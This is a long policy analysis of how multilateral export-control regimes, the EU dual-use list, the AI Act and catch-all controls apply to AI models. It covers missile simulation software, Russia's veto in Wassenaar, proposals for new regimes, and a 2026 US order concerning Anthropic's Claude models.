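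Whether Item 16 covers the network also depends on the missile's size and type. If the missile could carry only 200 kilograms for 250 kilometres, the same network would fall outside Item 16, although a national military list would probably still cover it. If the company instead made a large civilian rocket for launching satellites, Item 16 would apply because that rocket is also in Category I. The peaceful purpose would not exempt the network, but it might make a licence easier to obtain.

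A company might also train a network on thousands of shapes, including cars, airliners and a few rockets, and sell it as a general tool for engineers. The network would probably fall outside Item 16, like most commercial airflow software. But according to the early handbook, engineers can tailor aerodynamic models to the shape of a specific missile. A customer could fine-tune the general network on its own missile and produce a listed model.

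### A general-purpose model that writes the same code

A user can get a similar result with a general-purpose language model by describing a rocket, asking for a program that calculates its drag and simulates its flight, and running that program. If the user has a civilian airflow program, the language model could also write the code to run it 1,000 times and train a neural network on the results.

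Item 16 probably does not cover the language model, because its developer trained it on a broad range of text and code and did not design it for a Category I missile. The same model can write a tax calculator or a program that simulates a football in flight.

Miller Canfield, a US law firm, wrote in an older article on simulation software that US controls can depend on the software's performance, the technical data it uses and the item it simulates. The missile company's network uses data about one listed missile and simulates only that missile. The language model was not built to simulate any particular item, and most of its training data is unrelated to missiles. High performance alone would not tie it to a listed missile.

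A program that the language model writes needs to be assessed separately from the model. If a user gives the model the dimensions of a Category I missile and the model writes a program for that missile, the program may be software specially designed for modelling a listed system. Sending it to a user abroad could require a licence even though the language model is unlisted. A short program that applies the drag formula to any object, like many in textbooks, would not meet the "specially designed" test.

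So an unlisted model can help a user produce a listed one. A missile programme that cannot buy the company's network could use a general-purpose model to build its own if it had the missile's design and enough computing power. It would still need engineers who could tell whether the results were right, and probably wind tunnel or flight data to check them against. Item 16 can keep such a programme from getting a finished network and the company's testing and experience, but it does much less to prevent it from getting help writing the code.

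### What the two regimes have said about AI

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) could raise AI through its Technical Experts Group, which it set up in 2013 and which meets when the NSG's main working body asks it to. According to an overview of the NSG that the IAEA circulated in May 2026, that body may ask the experts whether the lists have "duly accounted for" new and emerging technologies and whether to add or delete entries. The overview does not mention AI, and neither do the slides that the NSG presented to diplomats in New York that month. Both are general introductions to the NSG's work, so they do not rule out a confidential discussion of AI.

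Less evidence is available for the MTCR. A short MTCR notice about the changes its technical experts made at the 2017 Dublin plenary mentions rocket motors with gel propellant and receivers for satellite navigation. It does not mention AI, which is unsurprising because it appeared years before general-purpose models could write simulation code. The cover of the 2023 Annex does not mention AI either, but it lists only the numbers of the entries that members changed.

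## The EU strategy on weapons of mass destruction and the EU control list

European exporters check a single EU list, Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821, which combines the lists of all four regimes. The EU also has a strategy against weapons of mass destruction, which sets its policy on export controls but does not determine which items need a licence. AI appears in the EU's latest report on the strategy, but mostly as a technology for armed forces to use.

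### The 2003 strategy

In December 2003, EU leaders adopted the Council of the European Union's *EU Strategy against Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*. In it, governments undertook to "prevent, deter, halt and, where possible, eliminate" weapons programmes of concern anywhere in the world. They described treaties and export control regimes as part of the first line of defence. If those failed, they could impose sanctions, intercept shipments and, where appropriate, use force.

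Much of the strategy's practical effect comes from the projects the EU funds under it. The European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, describes them in its *Implementation Progress Report 2025*, published in July 2026. The EU has given €67 million to the IAEA's nuclear security work since 2003. It has also budgeted almost €147 million for 2021–27 to help partner countries reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and it pays for a programme that helps other governments strengthen their export controls.

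The strategy contains no control list, technical parameters or licence requirements, and it cannot classify an item. If EU leaders added a sentence calling protein design models a proliferation risk, a company in Munich could still send one to Brazil without a licence, unless the end use or the customer gave cause for concern. The legal position would change only if the model were added to Annex I.

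On export controls, EU governments agreed to coordinate their positions within the regimes, support the membership of countries joining the EU, and exchange more information about suspicious buyers. They also wanted every regime to have a catch-all clause, which can apply to an unlisted AI model, and stronger controls on intangible transfers, such as sending model weights over the internet. These last two aims matter more for AI models, although nobody had such models in mind in 2003. The NSG later adopted a catch-all rule and Wassenaar issued guidance on intangible transfers, though governments outside the EU may have wanted both just as much.

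The drafters called their measures a "living action plan" and intended to update it every six months. The EU has since added documents to the strategy without replacing it. Ministers endorsed "New Lines for Action" in December 2008. A list kept by the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, an EU-funded group of think tanks, also includes conclusions from October 2013 on new proliferation challenges. The EEAS still describes the strategy as based on the 2003 and 2008 texts, which are much older than today's general-purpose AI models, and names no later revision.

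### AI in the progress report

The EEAS's chapter on the export control regimes covers their meetings, members and list changes but does not mention AI. This omission is weak evidence about what the regimes discussed. The EEAS writes that the EU joined discussions at the Australia Group's plenary in July 2025, including an exchange on scientific and technological progress. The chair's statement from that plenary has a sentence on the benefits and risks of AI, which the EEAS did not repeat. The regimes also keep their deliberations confidential, so the EEAS could not have reported much more.

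The next chapter, on emerging technologies, discusses AI, mostly its use by armed forces. It describes UN talks on autonomous weapons and a December 2025 General Assembly resolution on military AI, which all EU member states co-sponsored. The EU told the UN that AI can make military operations faster and more precise, and can reduce costs by predicting when equipment needs maintenance. It also warned that greater speed could lead to misperceptions and unintended escalation, and make it harder to keep human control over the use of force.

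These concerns are about how an army uses an AI system, whereas export controls govern who may obtain one. Neither this chapter nor the chapters on chemical and biological weapons discuss whether an AI model could help someone make such a weapon. In 2025, however, the EU pressed for a permanent way to review scientific developments under the Biological Weapons Convention, and such a review could cover biological design tools.

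The EU also funds some research on AI under the strategy. The UN's disarmament office and SIPRI ran a project on responsible innovation in AI, which finished in 2025. In March 2025, the EU began funding another project at the UN's disarmament research institute to monitor new technologies and their impact on arms control. The same month, the consortium of think tanks held a webinar on export controls and cloud laboratories, where automated equipment carries out experiments that customers order over the internet. These laboratories raise a problem similar to that of remote access to AI models, because the customer receives the results without the equipment crossing a border.

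### What Annex I covers

Annex I has ten categories, numbered 0 to 9, each with the usual five lettered sections. The code for each entry also shows where the control came from. In 3B501, for example, the 3 stands for electronics and the B for test and production equipment. The 5 marks an item that EU member states accepted but the regimes had not agreed on. In the same position, a 0 usually means Wassenaar, a 1 the MTCR, a 2 the NSG and a 3 the Australia Group. If Wassenaar listed AI models as software in its computer category, the EU code would begin with 4D0.

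An exporter needs authorisation to send an item listed in Annex I out of the EU. The European Commission notes that the controls also extend to items passing through the EU. Transfers between member states need authorisation only for the especially sensitive items in a shorter list, Annex IV. If an AI model were listed in Annex I but not in Annex IV, a French developer could copy its weights to a data centre in Finland without authorisation, but would need authorisation to copy them to one in India. Annex II contains general authorisations, which allow exports of certain items to certain countries without a separate application for each customer.

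Annex I also applies the regimes' controls in EU countries that do not belong to them. Eighteen member states are in the MTCR, and the other nine have applied but been blocked for years. Estonia is one of the nine, but an Estonian company still needs a licence to export software specially designed to simulate a large satellite launcher, because the EU list includes the MTCR's controls on it. The EU belongs only to the Australia Group and has observer status in the NSG. If it wanted Wassenaar to list AI models, one or more of its member states would have to make the proposal.

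### How the Commission changes the list

The Commission amends Annex I through delegated regulations, which do not need the full legislative procedure. Article 17 of the Regulation, as quoted by Akin Gump, limits this power by requiring amendments to be "in conformity with the relevant obligations and commitments" that member states have accepted in the regimes. The Commission therefore cannot list AI models simply because it considers them dangerous. Governments must first commit to controlling them, although since 2025 the Commission has also listed some items that a regime had failed to agree on, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*.

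The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) lists six updates to the control list between September 2021 and December 2025.

| Delegated regulation | Adopted | Published | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022/1 | 20 October 2021 | 6 January 2022 | 78 |
| 2023/66 | 21 October 2022 | 11 January 2023 | 82 |
| 2023/996 | 23 February 2023 | 25 May 2023 | 91 |
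| 2023/2616 | 15 September 2023 | 15 December 2023 | 91 |
| 2024/2547 | 5 September 2024 | 7 November 2024 | 63 |
| 2025/2003 | 8 September 2025 | 14 November 2025 | 67 |

Most of this interval is a scrutiny period in which the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can object. The Commission can sometimes act much faster. In May 2022 it removed Russia from the countries covered by the EU's general authorisations and published the change the next day. But that decision concerned a destination, so it didn't require a technical description of a new item.

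Preparing an update takes longer than scrutinising it. The European Commission (2025) sent documents for the 2025 update to Parliament and the Council on 5 June. A week later it consulted its Dual-Use Coordination Group, where member states are represented, and three months after that it adopted the update.

Wassenaar's members held their plenary on 3 and 4 December 2025. The Austrian Parliament's *2026 Update of the EU Dual Use Control List* (2026) records working papers for meetings of the Council's dual-use working party on 27 January and 21 April 2026. The Commission announced the update on 14 September, more than nine months after the plenary, and it took effect on 20 November. The April working paper had restricted circulation, so outsiders could not easily learn whether any government had raised AI models.

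The Commission's power to amend the list ran for five years from September 2021. In July 2026, the Commission called for a tacit extension of another five years, which needs no new vote unless Parliament or the Council objects. It is also evaluating the whole Regulation, and its *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence* invited comments until 15 October 2026. The evaluation could lead to a proposal to change Article 17, but Parliament and the Council would have to pass the change as ordinary legislation.

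### The November 2026 update

The latest update, Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/2288, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 19 November 2026. According to The Brussels Times, it reflects decisions that Wassenaar, the Australia Group and the NSG took in 2025, along with additional commitments by EU member states. None of the changes came from the MTCR, presumably because its members could not agree on a chair and held no plenary that year.

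Several additions cover equipment for making advanced chips, including those that train and run AI models. They include equipment for extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints very fine patterns on silicon, machines that deposit thin layers of molybdenum and ruthenium, and machines that clean wafers one at a time. The update also expands the list of controlled integrated circuits. These entries could make it harder for a foreign company to build or buy AI hardware, but they do not control trained models.

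AEB reports that the update also adds "certain libraries" in the area of information security. These are probably collections of ready-made code that other programs use, for example to encrypt messages. An AI model could help write such a library but would not normally be one.

No published summary of the update mentions an entry for AI models. AEB's account draws on the Commission's press release, and the Commission would have had good reason to mention the first such entry in the EU list. The omission is fairly strong evidence that the regulation contains no general entry for AI models. It is weaker evidence about narrow software controls, which a summary can leave out or describe as briefly as the libraries. A company exporting a specialised model would still have to check the regulation's full text.

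New hardware entries can also extend existing controls to more software, as happened with DNA synthesisers in 2025. A model trained to run one of the newly listed wafer-cleaning machines might now need a licence, even though the update does not mention AI. This depends on whether the software section for electronics covers programs for those machines.

### What the AI Act does about weapons risks

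The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses the risk that general-purpose models will help people make weapons. The Act regulates placing a model on the EU market, not exporting it. An American or Chinese developer must comply if it offers its model in the EU, even though nothing leaves the EU when a European customer uses the model.

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which broadly means they are capable enough to cause serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training a model with 500 billion weights on 30 trillion tokens would take about nine times that amount. The developer would have to test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act's preamble mentions chemical, biological, radiological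 and nuclear risks among those to consider, including the possibility that a model will make weapons of these kinds easier to develop or obtain.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet these obligations. Signatories agree to assess four specified risks, including the risk that a model will help someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. They set a limit on acceptable risk in advance, test the model against it, and add safeguards if the model exceeds it. They also agree to secure the weights of their most capable models against theft. This serves some of the same purpose as an export control, because a weapons programme that was unable to buy a model could otherwise steal it.

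The EEAS writes that the AI Act "also covers dual use" and is therefore likely to affect military AI, although the Act excludes systems developed only for military use. The EEAS is using "dual use" in its everyday sense, so a model can be dual-use without being on the EU control list (Annex I). Its developer does not need an export licence merely because the AI Act applies.

Suppose a company in Paris trains a model with systemic risk that can substantially help someone make a nerve agent. If the company offers the model in the EU, it must assess and reduce that risk. If it sells the weights only to one customer outside the EU, the Act's market rules probably do not apply. The company would then need an export licence only if the model fell under an existing software or technology entry or French officials used a catch-all control. Even if the company also sold the model in the EU, its safeguards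 might not last abroad, because a customer with the weights could retrain the model to remove them.

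## Consensus decisions and the controls adopted without Russia

The EU list includes some items that no regime has listed. Wassenaar members discussed controls on them, Russia objected, and the EU adopted the controls anyway. These items help test an obvious explanation for why no regime lists AI models, which is that Russia would veto any entry for them.

### How a proposal becomes a list entry

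A change to the Wassenaar list starts with a proposal from a national delegation. If Japan wanted to add AI models, its officials would draft an entry with technical parameters and submit it to the Experts Group, where specialists from the member states review the lists. Other delegations might question the threshold or ask for a research exception, and Japan would probably revise its draft several times. If the experts agreed on a text, it would go to the annual plenary for adoption.

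If 41 members accept a proposed text and one does not, the list stays the same. The proposing country can change the text to satisfy the objector, try again the next year or give up. The objector does not have to explain itself in public. Adding a technology can take up to three years, according to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, a 2024 analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

The NSG works in a similar way. Its Consultative Group meets three times a year to discuss the NSG's guidelines and lists, and its plenary meets once a year.

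The regimes also need consensus to admit members, issue public statements and choose a chair. A government can therefore hold up a regime's work without objecting to any particular item.

### What the regimes have agreed since 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and Wassenaar has failed to adopt several major proposals since that year. In a June 2026 analysis for SIPRI, Bromley and Maletta write that Russia has been using its membership of Wassenaar, the NSG and the MTCR to veto new list items. In its memorandum to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025* (2025), the European Commission blamed Russia's behaviour for the small number of changes the regimes made in 2024.

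Russia has often vetoed Wassenaar controls on technologies relevant to its own military capabilities, according to *Export Controls Beyond Security*, an Atlantic Council brief. Russia would probably oppose an entry for advanced AI models for the same reason, since its developers are well behind the leading American ones and a control could cut it off from better models.

Wassenaar members have still agreed on modest changes. In 2025, according to the EEAS, they raised the energy density at which rechargeable batteries need a licence, revised the power thresholds for lasers and clarified the entry for acoustic seabed survey equipment. Many of the other changes were editorial. The higher battery threshold removes some batteries from the list, and a government that wants to import such goods has little reason to veto a relaxation.

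The MTCR has had more trouble. Brockmann and Héau report in *The multilateral export control regimes* that its members met in Rio de Janeiro in late 2023 but could not agree on a public statement or, apparently, on the next chair. In 2025 a dispute over the chair prevented the plenary. The EEAS does not name the country or countries responsible, so Russia may not have been the only obstacle.

The NSG issued no public statement from its plenaries in 2022, 2023 or 2025. At the 2025 meeting, members confirmed Argentina as the group's chair until the end of 2026 but could not agree on who would chair the next plenary. They still changed the group's control lists in 2025.

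In June 2026, Bromley and Maletta described Russia's veto as arguably the regimes' most significant challenge. The Australia Group, which Russia has never joined, held its plenary that month as usual. Wassenaar's next plenary, chaired by South Korea, was due in Vienna in December, and no news of its outcome had appeared by 5 December.

### National controls in parallel

Governments that supported the blocked proposals began writing them into their own laws. People often call this approach "Wassenaar minus one", although some use the term to mean expelling Russia or starting a new regime. CSIS lists the main steps in 2024.

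| Date | Country | Main technologies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February | France | Quantum computers, advanced chips |
| 11 March | United Kingdom | Quantum computers, chips, additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) |
| 19 June | Canada | Quantum computers, advanced chips |
| 1 July | Italy | Quantum technologies, chips |
| 6 September | United States | Quantum computers, chipmaking equipment, technology for gate-all-around transistors, additive manufacturing |
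| 7 September | Netherlands | Advanced chipmaking equipment |
| 8 September | Japan | Quantum computers, chips, scanning electron microscopes |

Spain and Norway also added controls that year. The lists overlap so much because governments had already discussed the technologies in Wassenaar. According to Bromley and Maletta, governments used it to discuss quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing even though it could not list them. Each government then adopted its own version, so the wording and legal form differ somewhat between countries.

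The United States' September 2024 rule encouraged its partners to adopt equivalent controls by creating a licence exception for exports to countries that had them. For example, if Japan controls a certain kind of quantum computer as strictly as the United States does, an American company can send one to Japan without applying for a licence. The exception covered 24 technologies. By late 2024, eleven countries (nine in Europe, plus Japan and Australia) qualified for at least some of them.

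Separate national lists caused a problem within the EU because goods can usually move freely between member states. If Spain required a licence to export a quantum computer and Portugal did not, a seller could move the machine to Portugal and export it from there. Valdis Dombrovskis, then a vice president of the European Commission, cited this kind of loophole when he argued for a single set of controls.

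EU law offers a partial remedy. A member state reports its national list to the Commission, which publishes it, and other member states can then require authorisation for exports of the same items. *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (Lester, 2026) describes the July 2026 edition, which covers three countries. Spain's list includes quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and surveillance systems, and the Dutch list concentrates on chipmaking equipment and related software. Finland's covers high-performance chips, including those used for AI, and related computers and technology.

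One member state could use this procedure to start a European control on AI models. If Finland listed models above a certain capability, Sweden could require a licence for the same models without writing its own definition. The control would probably not cover open-weight models, because the public-domain exemption in the EU's general notes applies to national lists unless an entry states otherwise.

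### The 500 series

In January 2024 the Commission proposed adding the blocked items to the common EU list. Article 17 was an obstacle because Wassenaar had not adopted controls on them.

The member states resolved this by making the commitments themselves. On 23 May 2025 they told the European Commission that they had all agreed to control additional items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The law firm Covington's *The EU's Strategic Use of Sanctions and Export Controls in 2026* (2026) explains that the Commission treated these as commitments the states had accepted as Wassenaar participants, even though the controls were not on Wassenaar's lists. Cyprus belongs to the EU but not to Wassenaar, so it must have accepted them in some other capacity, which the word "also" allows.

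The Commission adopted the controls in September 2025, and they took effect in November. The table, based on summaries by Hogan Lovells and Akin Gump, shows the main technologies in that year's update that regimes had discussed but not agreed to list.

| Area | Examples of items | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum technology | Quantum computers (entry 4A506), signal amplifiers, cryogenic cooling systems | Running quantum calculations, reading faint signals and keeping devices cold |
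| Chipmaking | Lithography, deposition and etching equipment; scanning electron microscopes | Printing, adding, removing and inspecting very thin layers on a wafer |
| Advanced computing | Field-programmable logic devices | Performing calculations on chips that users can reconfigure |
| Additive manufacturing | 3D printers and additives for metal powders | Making complex metal parts |
| High-temperature materials | Coatings | Protecting parts exposed to extreme heat |

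The summaries cover the whole update, so some items in these areas may have come from a regime. They also include peptide synthesisers, which the Australia Group had agreed in 2024 to control.

The UK adopted similar entries from 16 December 2025, according to EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025). The EU expanded the series in its November 2026 update, with additions that AEB lists under 3A501 and 3B501.

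Neither these summaries nor Lester's account of the Spanish, Dutch and Finnish lists mentions an AI model, but they could have omitted software wording that happens to cover a narrow model.

In January 2025, the United States, acting alone, wrote an export control entry for AI model weights. No other Wassenaar member or US ally is known to have written one.

### Does Russia's veto explain the absence of AI models?

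The timing makes the explanation plausible. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, nine months after the invasion of Ukraine. Russia has been blocking additions to the most suitable list for almost the whole time that governments have worried about general-purpose models.

But Russia cannot block decisions in the Australia Group, which has discussed AI without announcing a control on it. The group's members added peptide synthesisers in 2024, which shows that they could still agree on new items in a field close to biological design tools.

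The 500 series is stronger evidence because it covers the same broad range of technologies as Wassenaar, and neither Russia nor China had a say in it. EU governments used it to control the hardware for making advanced chips and some of the chips, but apparently not the models that run on them. National lists are stronger evidence still, since a government can add an item to its own list without any other government's agreement. Finland, for example, added AI chips to its list.

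Russia's veto also cannot explain what happened before 2022. The American proposal on geospatial imagery software apparently failed, and it had presumably reached Wassenaar more than a year before the invasion. Any member, including Russia, might have objected to it.

#### Proposals that nobody makes

A defender of the veto explanation could reply that Russia's influence begins before a vote. Drafting an entry takes engineers and lawyers months, and a delegation might not bother if it expects Russia to reject the result. The 500 series would not correct for this, because its items started as Wassenaar proposals, and allied states had no text to copy if no delegation drafted an AI entry. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a summary from its 2026 yearbook, describes the items in the series as ones that states had "proposed and discussed" at Wassenaar.

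Security concerns could also discourage a delegation from proposing an entry for AI models, because it would have to explain to Russian officials, among others, which abilities it considers dangerous and perhaps how to test for them. *Export Controls Beyond Security* reports that Russia may have used the information that Wassenaar members share to collect intelligence.

Russia's veto in Wassenaar was a more convincing explanation for the lack of an AI entry in 2022 and 2023 than it is now. Since 2024, governments have known that a proposal can fail there and still become law in much of Europe, North America and Japan. They can also discuss a sensitive draft among themselves first. The veto may have delayed work on an AI entry, but it does not explain why no group of allies has adopted one since.

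#### Disagreement among allies

Allied governments may disagree about whether to control AI models. CSIS describes European concern about controls that seem to target China, which could retaliate against European trade and investment. It also suggests that a new arrangement would need to avoid disproportionately benefiting American companies. Listing AI models could raise both concerns. American developers have the most capable models, and European companies that rely on them might fear that the US government would use a common control to decide who gets access.

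The European Commission acted in 2025 after all 27 EU member states had accepted the new controls. If it requires the same unanimity for AI models, one government could block a listing, much as Russia can in Wassenaar. France might object, for example, because its leading AI company, Mistral, publishes the weights of many of its models.

The United States would be the government most likely to lead an effort to control AI models, but it has become less interested in working through the regimes. According to Bromley and Maletta, the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings in March 2025 and sharply reduced its staff's contact with foreign governments. They also write that the Trump administration has used export controls as bargaining chips in trade talks with China. Other governments might hesitate to copy an American control if they thought the United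 States could trade it away a few months later.

Disagreement therefore explains more than Russia's veto does, because it also applies where Russia has no vote. But the evidence for it is indirect. CSIS describes general differences over China and new regimes, and no government has publicly said that it opposed an AI entry.

#### What confidentiality hides

Because the regimes deliberate in confidence, the public record of proposals is incomplete. The blocked controls on quantum computers became public largely because governments adopted them nationally. A failed proposal on AI models might leave no public trace if no government adopted it nationally.

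The one hint of an attempt to control AI through the Wassenaar Arrangement is a 2024 CSIS reference to an effort to bring "highly advanced artificial intelligence applications" into the framework. CSIS gave no source and named no country, and a control on applications might not cover the underlying models. The reference makes it somewhat more likely that officials discussed AI, but it does not show that a delegation submitted a written proposal.

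### Proposals for a smaller regime

Some experts think that allied countries need a new regime whose members could agree more easily. Kevin Wolf, a former US Commerce Department official, made an early case for one in *Plurilateral Controls and a New Export Control Regime Are Needed*, his testimony to a Senate committee in February 2023. "Plurilateral" controls are those that a few countries agree on among themselves.

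Wolf and Weinstein argue that allied governments have already shown that they can change their laws to control items outside the regime lists. In a separate article, they warn that creating a new regime may take many years and recommend that allies first agree on the legal powers and resources that each national export control agency needs. Without these, a country could promise to control AI models and then find that its law does not cover remote access, or that its licensing office has nobody who can assess a model.

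Proposals differ on how many regimes to create. CSIS reports support for small groups modelled on the G7 that would include important technology producers such as South Korea, Australia and the Netherlands. Another option is several regimes, each covering one sector. CSIS's *Export Controls and Intangible Goods* leaves that choice open but argues that any new regime will need better ways to govern AI systems and other goods that can cross a border without being shipped. A regime devoted to AI could write its own definitions of exports and published material, whereas Wassenaar would have to fit models into rules that also apply to lasers and machine tools.

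Expelling Russia from Wassenaar is hardly possible, though it would avoid the need for a new body. Wassenaar has no procedure for expulsion, and creating one would need Russia's consent. CSIS adds that an attempt could alienate other members and cause several to leave.

Abandoning Wassenaar outright would also have disadvantages. Many countries' laws rely on its lists, and places outside it, including Taiwan, Singapore and Israel, have adopted similar controls. A new group's lists would not be as widely adopted at first. India and Turkey belong to Wassenaar but might not be invited to a smaller group, or might not want to join one that appeared to be directed against China.

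Countries outside the regimes already object to them. Brockmann and Héau report that China and several developing states have used a UN committee to accuse the regimes of restricting exports for peaceful purposes. The UN General Assembly adopted a third resolution on the subject in 2024, which SIPRI says highlighted many states' criticism. Export controls on AI models by a group of rich suppliers would probably strengthen these complaints, particularly if the controls denied poorer countries tools for medicine or education.

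Bromley and Maletta are sceptical of a new regime, noting that earlier proposals gained little support and that the existing four have continued to function. They suggest instead reviewing China's old applications to the three regimes it has not joined. Admitting China would bring in the other main producer of AI models. But China would also gain a veto, and its developers publish some of the most capable open-weight models.

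A regime of allied suppliers would suit chipmaking equipment better than AI models. Companies in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States make most of the world's advanced chipmaking machines, so a buyer refused by those countries has few alternatives. But someone who cannot get an American AI model can download a Chinese one if they accept somewhat weaker performance. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress that SIPRI's analysts describe, reflects this difference by proposing to work with partner countries to align controls on chipmaking equipment.

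The American licence exception is a more modest alternative because it rewards countries for matching controls without requiring them to join anything. CSIS reports that some experts see this system as the future of export controls and as effectively a regime already. In principle, the United States could extend it to AI models by listing them and waiving licences for countries that did the same. If few countries joined, the United States might go back to applying its own rules to foreign companies. The exception also depends on officials knowing which countries have companies that matter in a given technology. Those countries can change quickly in the case of AI models, since a new developer needs computing power and skilled staff but no specialised factory.

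## Controls on unlisted items and the 2026 US order on Claude models

All four regimes have agreed on some form of catch-all control, which can require a licence for an unlisted item, including an AI model, because of its recipient or intended use. Brockmann concludes in an analysis for SIPRI that export controls already extend to AI models destined for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Catch-all controls do not fully replace a list entry for AI models, however, because they work only when somebody knows or suspects what the recipient intends, and they suit some ways of supplying a model much better than others.

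### How a catch-all control works

The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) and the MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer* describe the control in almost the same words. Article 4 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) puts similar wording into law. Wassenaar members made a narrower commitment. According to the Arms Control Association, they promised to regulate dual-use goods better when the buyer is under an arms embargo and wants them for a military purpose.

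| Source of the control | Uses that can trigger a licence requirement |
|---|---|
| NSG | Nuclear explosive activities |
| Australia Group | Chemical or biological weapons activities |
| MTCR | Systems for delivering weapons of mass destruction, except manned aircraft |
| Wassenaar | Military use by a buyer under an arms embargo |
| EU, Article 4 | Nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and missiles that can deliver them; certain military uses in a country under an arms embargo; parts for military items that someone exported from the EU illegally |

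Suppose a company in Lyon wants to sell the weights of a chemistry model to a foreign laboratory. No list covers the model, so the company can normally send it without a licence. French officials then learn that the laboratory may be working on nerve agents, and they inform the company that the model "may be intended" for chemical weapons. From then on the company needs authorisation to export it, and the officials do not have to prove what the laboratory is planning.

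The company might instead find out for itself, for example if the laboratory describes its project in an email. It must then notify the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence.

If the company only suspects a weapons use, its duty depends on where it is. EU member states can choose to require a licence when an exporter has "grounds for suspecting" one of the listed uses. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026) shows that 15 countries and two of Belgium's regions do so. The other 11 countries, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, do not. A company in Milan with the same suspicion would need a licence, while the one in Lyon would not unless officials contacted it.

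A refusal also has less effect abroad than it would for a listed item. EU rules on examining other members' refusals also cover unlisted items. The Australia Group encourages its members to exchange information about refusals involving unlisted items, but its "no undercut" policy does not apply to them. If France refused the sale, a government outside the EU could let one of its own companies supply a similar model to the same laboratory without consulting France.

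EU law has a second catch-all control, for products specially designed for covert surveillance. It applies when a buyer may use them for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. An AI model designed to pick out dissidents from intercepted messages could fall under it. If all member states agree that a certain kind of surveillance export should need a licence, the Commission publishes the details, and the member states must consider supporting the product's addition to the regimes' lists.

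### Do catch-all controls make an AI entry unnecessary?

Catch-all controls avoid several of the problems with writing a list entry for AI models. They have no compute threshold for developers to outgrow, and members do not have to agree on a capability test. They can cover a general-purpose model that is not specially designed for any particular weapon, because they depend on the recipient's plans. Civilian customers can continue as before. When a developer sends weights to one known laboratory, a catch-all control may work about as well as a list entry if officials have good intelligence about the laboratory.

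One weakness is the narrow range of uses covered. The EU rule covers military use only in countries under an arms embargo, and only if the buyer builds the item into a listed military product or uses it to help make one. An embargoed army that used a chatbot to plan supplies or translate intercepted messages would probably be doing neither. Article 4 also does not cover hacking by criminals or by the intelligence service of a country not under an embargo. Brockmann suggests that governments extend their military controls to more high-risk buyers and state which uses of AI should trigger them, such as fully autonomous weapons.

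Catch-all controls also stop an unlisted model from going abroad only if someone already has a reason for concern. If a model is listed, its developer must apply for a licence before exporting it, so officials can investigate the customer first. Relying on someone to spot a problem beforehand is manageable for a company with ten foreign customers, but not for one with millions of customers who sign up with little more than an email address and a credit card.

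Automatic monitoring does not solve this. Suppose a developer has 100 million foreign users, 100 of whom work for weapons programmes, and its software flags 99 per cent of those 100 and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 99 weapons workers and about 100,000 innocent users, so roughly one flagged user in a thousand would be a real case. Investigators could narrow the group by reading conversations, but few licensing offices could handle that many reports.

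The duty to notify also gives developers an incentive not to keep records or look for misuse, because doing so makes them more likely to become "aware" of a weapons project, which they must then report to the authorities. The "grounds for suspecting" rule reduces this incentive somewhat, but only in countries that have chosen to adopt it.

Published weights are even harder to control because the developer does not know who will download them. Officials could inform the developer before publication that a weapons programme might be among the recipients. The EU wording is perhaps broad enough to allow this, since it covers items that "may be intended" for weapons "in their entirety or in part". The public-domain exemption might not protect the developer, because it appears in the notes on listed items and Article 4 does not repeat it. But officials could give the same warning about almost any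 capable open-weight model, and it would be useless once the weights were online.

### Remote access under different laws

A catch-all control applies only to exports, and governments disagree about whether remote access counts as one. The EU definition is broader than the Australia Group's "actual shipment or transmission" because it includes "making available in an electronic form" software or technology to people outside the EU. A developer could argue that it makes only the model's answers available, since the subscriber never obtains the model. An official could reply that software is available to anyone who can run it whenever they like. The Regulation's preamble mentions transmissions "to a cloud" and suggests simpler licences for some of them, but that passage is about sending software to a cloud service and does not settle whether it is an export when someone outside the EU uses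 software already there.

EU controls on technical assistance might also apply to chatbots, because they cover advice and instruction given electronically. A developer might be providing such assistance if its chatbot guided a foreign engineer through the production of a listed missile part. But the developer would need authorisation only if officials had informed it of a prohibited use, and the controls exempt information in the public domain.

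China's draft list includes a rule on remote access. The US Bureau of Industry and Security had not treated cloud computing services as exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The order to Anthropic departed from that position.

### From the release to the order

US officials can require a single company to get a licence for a named export by sending it an is-informed letter. The letter takes effect immediately, and the government does not have to publish it or ask for comments first. The Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains. Public restrictions on the same buyers have often followed.

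Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. A week before the release, President Trump issued an executive order setting up a voluntary system for developers to show new models to the government up to 30 days early.

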